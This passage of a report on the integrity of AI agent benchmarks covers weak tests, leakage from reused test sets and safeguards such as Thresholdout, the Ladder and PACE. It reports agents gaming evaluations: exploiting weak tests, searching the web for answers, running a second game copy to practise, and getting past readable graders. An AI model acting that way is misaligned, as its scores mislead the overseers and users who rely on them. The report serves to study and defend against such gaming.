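Houlamy and colleagues found weak tests in 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks (43%) but only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE (4%). The attacker had at most two attempts per task, so more tasks may have weak tests.

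The earlier example agent, which solves 30% of its tasks, would score about 60% if 43% of the others had weak tests and it exploited every one. Only half of its passes would be real. This is a worst case, because an honest agent would rarely do so well by accident. But once secure grading has blocked the other ways to cheat, exploiting weak tests is among the easiest ways left to pass without doing the work, so training by reward would favour it.

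SplitBench's conversions leave such tests unchanged by design, which made the comparison with the native graders possible but leaves repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers. Houlamy and colleagues plan to publish every attack that passed, which would give maintainers a list of tasks to start with.

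## What repeated use of an unchanged test set gives away

Even if the ABS tests had no gaps, a trusted judge compared the results, and the agent could neither read nor change anything in the frozen set, the agent's developers would still see a score after every run. If they edit the agent, run the tests again and keep whichever version scores higher, information about the tests leaks into the agent without anyone opening a file. The agent gradually comes to fit those particular tests, and its score rises faster than its ability.

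### How much a score can reveal

If a quiz has 200 yes/no questions, someone who answers them all, changes one answer and resubmits can tell from the new score whether the changed answer is right. Repeating this for each question reveals the whole answer key after 201 submissions.

Counting gives a general limit. If a report can take *b* different values, *t* reports can form at most *b*ᵗ different sequences, so together they reveal at most

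log₂(*b*ᵗ) = *t* log₂ *b* bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. The number of correct answers on a 200-item test can be anything from 0 to 200, so *b* is 201.

| What the evaluator reports | Possible values | Limit for one report | Limit for 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the version beat the best so far | 2 | 1 bit | 100 bits |
| The score, rounded to the nearest 5 points | 21 | 4.4 bits | 439 bits |
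| The number of correct answers | 201 | 7.7 bits | 765 bits |
| A pass or fail for every item | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits | 20,000 bits |

Rounding helps less than one might expect, since a tenfold cut in the number of possible scores reduces the bits by less than half. Reporting each item separately reveals far more, and on the yes/no quiz one such report gives away the entire key. Most reports reveal less than the limit, because developers can roughly predict the score before they see it.

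*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves that if a version chosen without any feedback has a probability of at most β of getting a badly misleading score, then after *k* bits of feedback the probability is at most 2ᵏβ. For a version fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the chance that its score on 200 items is more than 15 points off at about 1 in 4,000. After ten one-bit reports, the theorem guarantees only that the chance is at most about 1 in 4, and after two ordinary scores the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and real developers usually do much less damage.

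### The best of 100 equal versions

Even developers who ignore the feedback while they work can be misled if they pick the highest score at the end. Suppose they test 100 versions on the same 200 items, every version has a true accuracy of 50%, and the versions' errors are independent. The standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points.

The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about 2.51 × 3.5 ≈ 9 points too high, or 59%. A version with a true accuracy of 55% would usually score below 59%.

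| Versions tried | Average excess of the best score, 200 items | Same, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |

The scores of real versions are correlated, because some items are hard for all of them and each version is often a small edit of an earlier one. If the scores of any two versions have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). When two versions differ in correctness on only 25 of the 200 items, ρ is 0.75 and the excess falls by half, to 4.4 points. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives this similarity between models as a reason developers can exploit less of the noise in a test set.

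The luck that all versions share doesn't go away, though. If the 200 items happen to be easy, every score is too high, typically by about 3 points when ρ is 0.75. That doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a system has reached a particular level.

### When developers use the feedback

Reusing a test set can inflate scores by more than selection alone can explain. Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each and labelled them at random, so that no method could predict the labels better than chance. They used half the examples for training and held back the other half for testing. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, combined 500 of them by vote, and tested the result on the held-out half. The reported accuracy was over 63%, because the analyst had already used the held-out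 half to check every attribute. The standard error was half a point, so picking the best of any realistic number of unrelated guesses could not have produced this result.

Repeated use of a test set seems to do much less harm in ordinary research. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, that found little evidence of severe overfitting. When other researchers rebuilt well-known image benchmarks from fresh data, absolute accuracy changed but the models' relative progress largely remained.

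One explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had an AI agent develop models while it watched scores on a validation set. A second agent, given only the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens, largely reproduced the results. A summary that short can contain little information about the quirks of the validation set.

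The explanation fails when an agent sets out to exploit the set. Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, and that advantage disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary. A good record among human researchers therefore offers little reassurance about an automated loop that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever scores higher.

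### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a set of examples that developers keep out of training and use for testing. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that answers many questions about a holdout while revealing little about it. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new version, it works as follows:

1. It computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training-set answer. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
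3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out, however the developer chooses the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout removed the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers gave 20 attributes a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

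The proof's formula requires about 55 million holdout examples to answer 100 questions with a budget of ten, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence. The experiment used 10,000 examples with looser settings. Thresholdout also requires training examples drawn from the same source as the holdout, and many agent benchmarks have no such training examples.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to be accurate about the best version so far. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an algorithm that uses this to reveal less about the test set. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the best published one by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the best published score, so developers can't learn from small changes.

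With a step of 5 points, the published score can improve only about 20 times, however many versions people submit. That keeps the number of possible report sequences small. For *k* submissions and *n* items, the guarantee is that the published best score is, with high probability, off by at most a constant times

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, a deliberate attack can produce an error that grows like √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. With 4,000 items, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies that error by ten but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 13%.

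A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed step. It compares each new submission with the previous best item by item and publishes a new score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt attacked it by submitting random answers and combining those that raised the score. The Ladder's scores stayed nearly accurate, while those on an imitation of Kaggle's leaderboard drifted well away from the true values. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's.

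The Ladder is weaker against someone with many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Small test sets also weaken its guarantees. Bertran and colleagues analysed a variant that reports only whether a version is the new best. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, it certifies the first score to within 2.4 points and the seventh to within 4.7. With 200 items, the same formula gives margins of 12 and 23.5 points. When the test set is large enough, the restriction seems to do little harm, since their agents did at least as well with one-bit reports as with full scores across eight datasets.

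Publishing a score for each category removes much of this protection, because a version can then be the best in many different ways. Allouah and Duchi used thousands of submissions to attack four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten categories. The leaderboard showed category scores only for versions that no earlier version had beaten in every category. Even so, in the worst tenth of trials, the best score was off by 8.4 points, averaged over the benchmarks, compared with 4.1 points when the leaderboard showed a single overall score. The attacker falsely came first in 95% of trials with category scores and 49% with a single score. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

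### PACE

Agents that modify themselves usually keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, replaces that rule with a statistical test. PACE runs the current version and the modified one on the same items and treats the comparison as a series of bets:

1. It starts with a stake of 1.
2. If both versions get an item right, or both get it wrong, the stake stays the same.
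3. If only the modified version is right, the stake grows by half. If only the current version is right, the stake halves.
4. If the stake reaches 20, the agent adopts the change. If the items run out first, it rejects the change.

Eight wins in a row bring the stake to 20 or more, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins. If the modified version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, even though PACE checks after every item and stops as soon as it can.

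ZayxShawn, an independent researcher, used 40 test items to test the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts. The researcher then checked whether each adopted change had helped, using another 120 problems that neither rule could use. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. In the other, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random.

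| Experiment and model size (billions of parameters) | Keeping every higher score: changes per run | Share that did not help | Effect on accuracy | PACE: changes per run | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement, 1.5 | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Real improvement, 3 | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No large improvement, 0.5 | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 |
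| No large improvement, 1.5 | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| No large improvement, 3 | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, PACE adopted the real improvement every time and nothing else, with about 18% fewer evaluations. The clearest difference is in the number of useless changes. The accuracy differences are less certain because each row comes from three or five runs, and ZayxShawn says the 20-point gap for the largest model is within the noise. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of items did equally well in the first experiment, so much of the benefit probably comes from requiring paired evidence at all. PACE also misses some small gains. When the harmful instruction was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average and the simple rule gained all 18.

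The 1-in-20 limit applies to each change separately, so 100 useless changes could still lead to five false adoptions. The proof also assumes that the items in each comparison are new to the modified version. An agent that has seen its results on the same 40 items may propose a change that helps only on those items, and PACE could accept it. ZayxShawn leaves this question to experiments, which so far cover only prompt edits in one family of small models.

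### Published tests and open networks

Limiting how many scores are released doesn't help if the answers are already public. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a version of GPT-2, a small and very old model, reached strong leaderboard scores on parts of a well-known benchmark after training on its public test sets, without getting better at the underlying tasks. Developers may also train on a test by accident, when the web pages they collect for training include it. An agent with network access can find the answers during the evaluation, as most of the cheating agents in Kouremetis and colleagues' study tried to do.

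These routes to the answers need different remedies. Cutting off the network stops the model from searching for answers during a run, but only new test items help if it learned them in training. Denying it read access to the evaluator's copy doesn't keep it from reading copies elsewhere.

### Private splits, fresh items and limited submissions

Kaggle divides its hidden test items into two parts. Competitors see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and the other part decides the final ranking. In the photo contest, the public leaderboard used 3,600 items and the final one used 8,400. Lu and colleagues use a similar split in the Meta-Agent Challenge.

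A private split removes the selection effect almost entirely if the evaluator uses it once. If the developers pick the best of their 100 equal versions on the public items, where it scores 59%, and then test only that version on 200 private items, it will score 50% on average. If they instead submit ten finalists and report the best private score, that score will exceed the version's true accuracy by 5.4 points on average. If the evaluator releases private scores every month, developers can use them to select versions, as they would with a public leaderboard.

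Limiting submissions reduces both problems without hiding anything more. Allowing 10 submissions instead of 100 cuts the information limit from 765 bits to 77, and the expected excess from 8.9 points to 5.4. The evaluator has to count submissions by organisation, or developers can get around the submission limit with extra accounts.

Replacing the test items counters the effect of repeated use, because developers can't have used earlier scores to choose a version of their system that suits items that did not yet exist. But new items cost money to write, and they may be harder or easier than the old ones. An evaluator who has kept the systems tested earlier can run some of them on both sets to measure the difference in difficulty, and then publish the new set under its own version number.

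Self-improving systems also need new evaluation material as they improve. Iacob and colleagues found that their search stalled on a fixed evaluation once every candidate scored about the same. Their system replaces evaluators at checkpoints spaced further and further apart. The gaps double by default, so 1,000 evaluations include only about ten checkpoints. They chose this spacing to reduce re-scoring, but it also limits how often the search uses the fixed examples that decide which evaluator is better. Those examples still gradually become less reliable, because several challengers may be compared on them at each checkpoint.

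### Closing the channels around ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. The benchmark has 25 public games, plus semi-private and fully private sets for claims about general ability.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, checked for ways a coding agent could get information it was not supposed to have. Early versions of the harness, the software that runs the agent and connects it to the game, relied on the agent not knowing which game it was playing. But they exposed enough for it to work out the game's real name, and it could search the web. They also relied on the agent playing only the scored game, but it could start a second copy and practise there without using up moves.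 Rodionov found one clear case of an agent improperly accessing information and one case in which an agent appeared to have used a second copy.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, uses a stricter harness. The agent runs in an isolated container where no file, setting or server reply contains the game's name or mentions ARC. General internet access and web search are off, and a filter allows only the connections the model needs. The game server refuses a second copy. Rodionov used no results from the earlier, leaky versions.

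The study also avoids a less obvious selection effect. If a technical failure ruined one of the 25 games, Rodionov reran all 25. Agents that struggle play longer and are therefore more likely to hit a failure, so rerunning only the interrupted games would have replaced more bad results than good ones.

An agent might still change its own configuration to switch web search back on, although Rodionov never saw this happen. A model might also recognise a public game from the screen alone, and two of the three models in the study came out after the games did. The newest, gpt-5.6-sol, completed every public level, in one set-up with 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. Rodionov takes this only as evidence that the public set is used up, since the study did not test the private games.

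### Secrecy and outside checking

Hiding a test set keeps both developers and critics from seeing it. The argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. Once the answers are online, any later model may have trained on them, and it's hard to prove that it hasn't. Publishing the grader is risky too. When Claude Opus 5 could read the graders that Zeng and colleagues had repaired, it got past them far more often.

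The case for publishing a test set is that owners miss their own mistakes. In FrontierMath, for example, many errors survived expert checks. Outsiders with access to the set can find wrong answers and tests that reject good work. They can also see whether the tasks favour one company's models, which matters most when the set's owner also sells a model. Salted commitments can prove that the owner has not changed the hidden answers, but they cannot prove that those answers were correct to begin with.

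Secrecy is also incomplete. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. Each published score also reveals a little more about the test.

The two sides partly want different things published, so an evaluator can give each side much of what it wants. It can publish the instructions, the scoring rules and some sample items, if the grader is designed to resist manipulation by people who know how it works. It can also let independent reviewers examine the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement, though this makes the items somewhat less secret and everyone else still has to rely on the reviewers' word.

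Retired items can be checked more openly. Suppose the evaluator picks 50 of the 200 items at random, replaces them and publishes them with their answers. If outsiders find five of the 50 wrong, the error rate among the 150 that are still secret is probably between 3% and 22%. The choice has to be random, because an evaluator who could pick the items would retire the best ones. Outsiders find the faulty items only after those items have affected scores, so an evaluation that informs a release decision still needs reviewers beforehand. For most other benchmarks, keeping items secret while they are in use and publishing them afterwards seems better.
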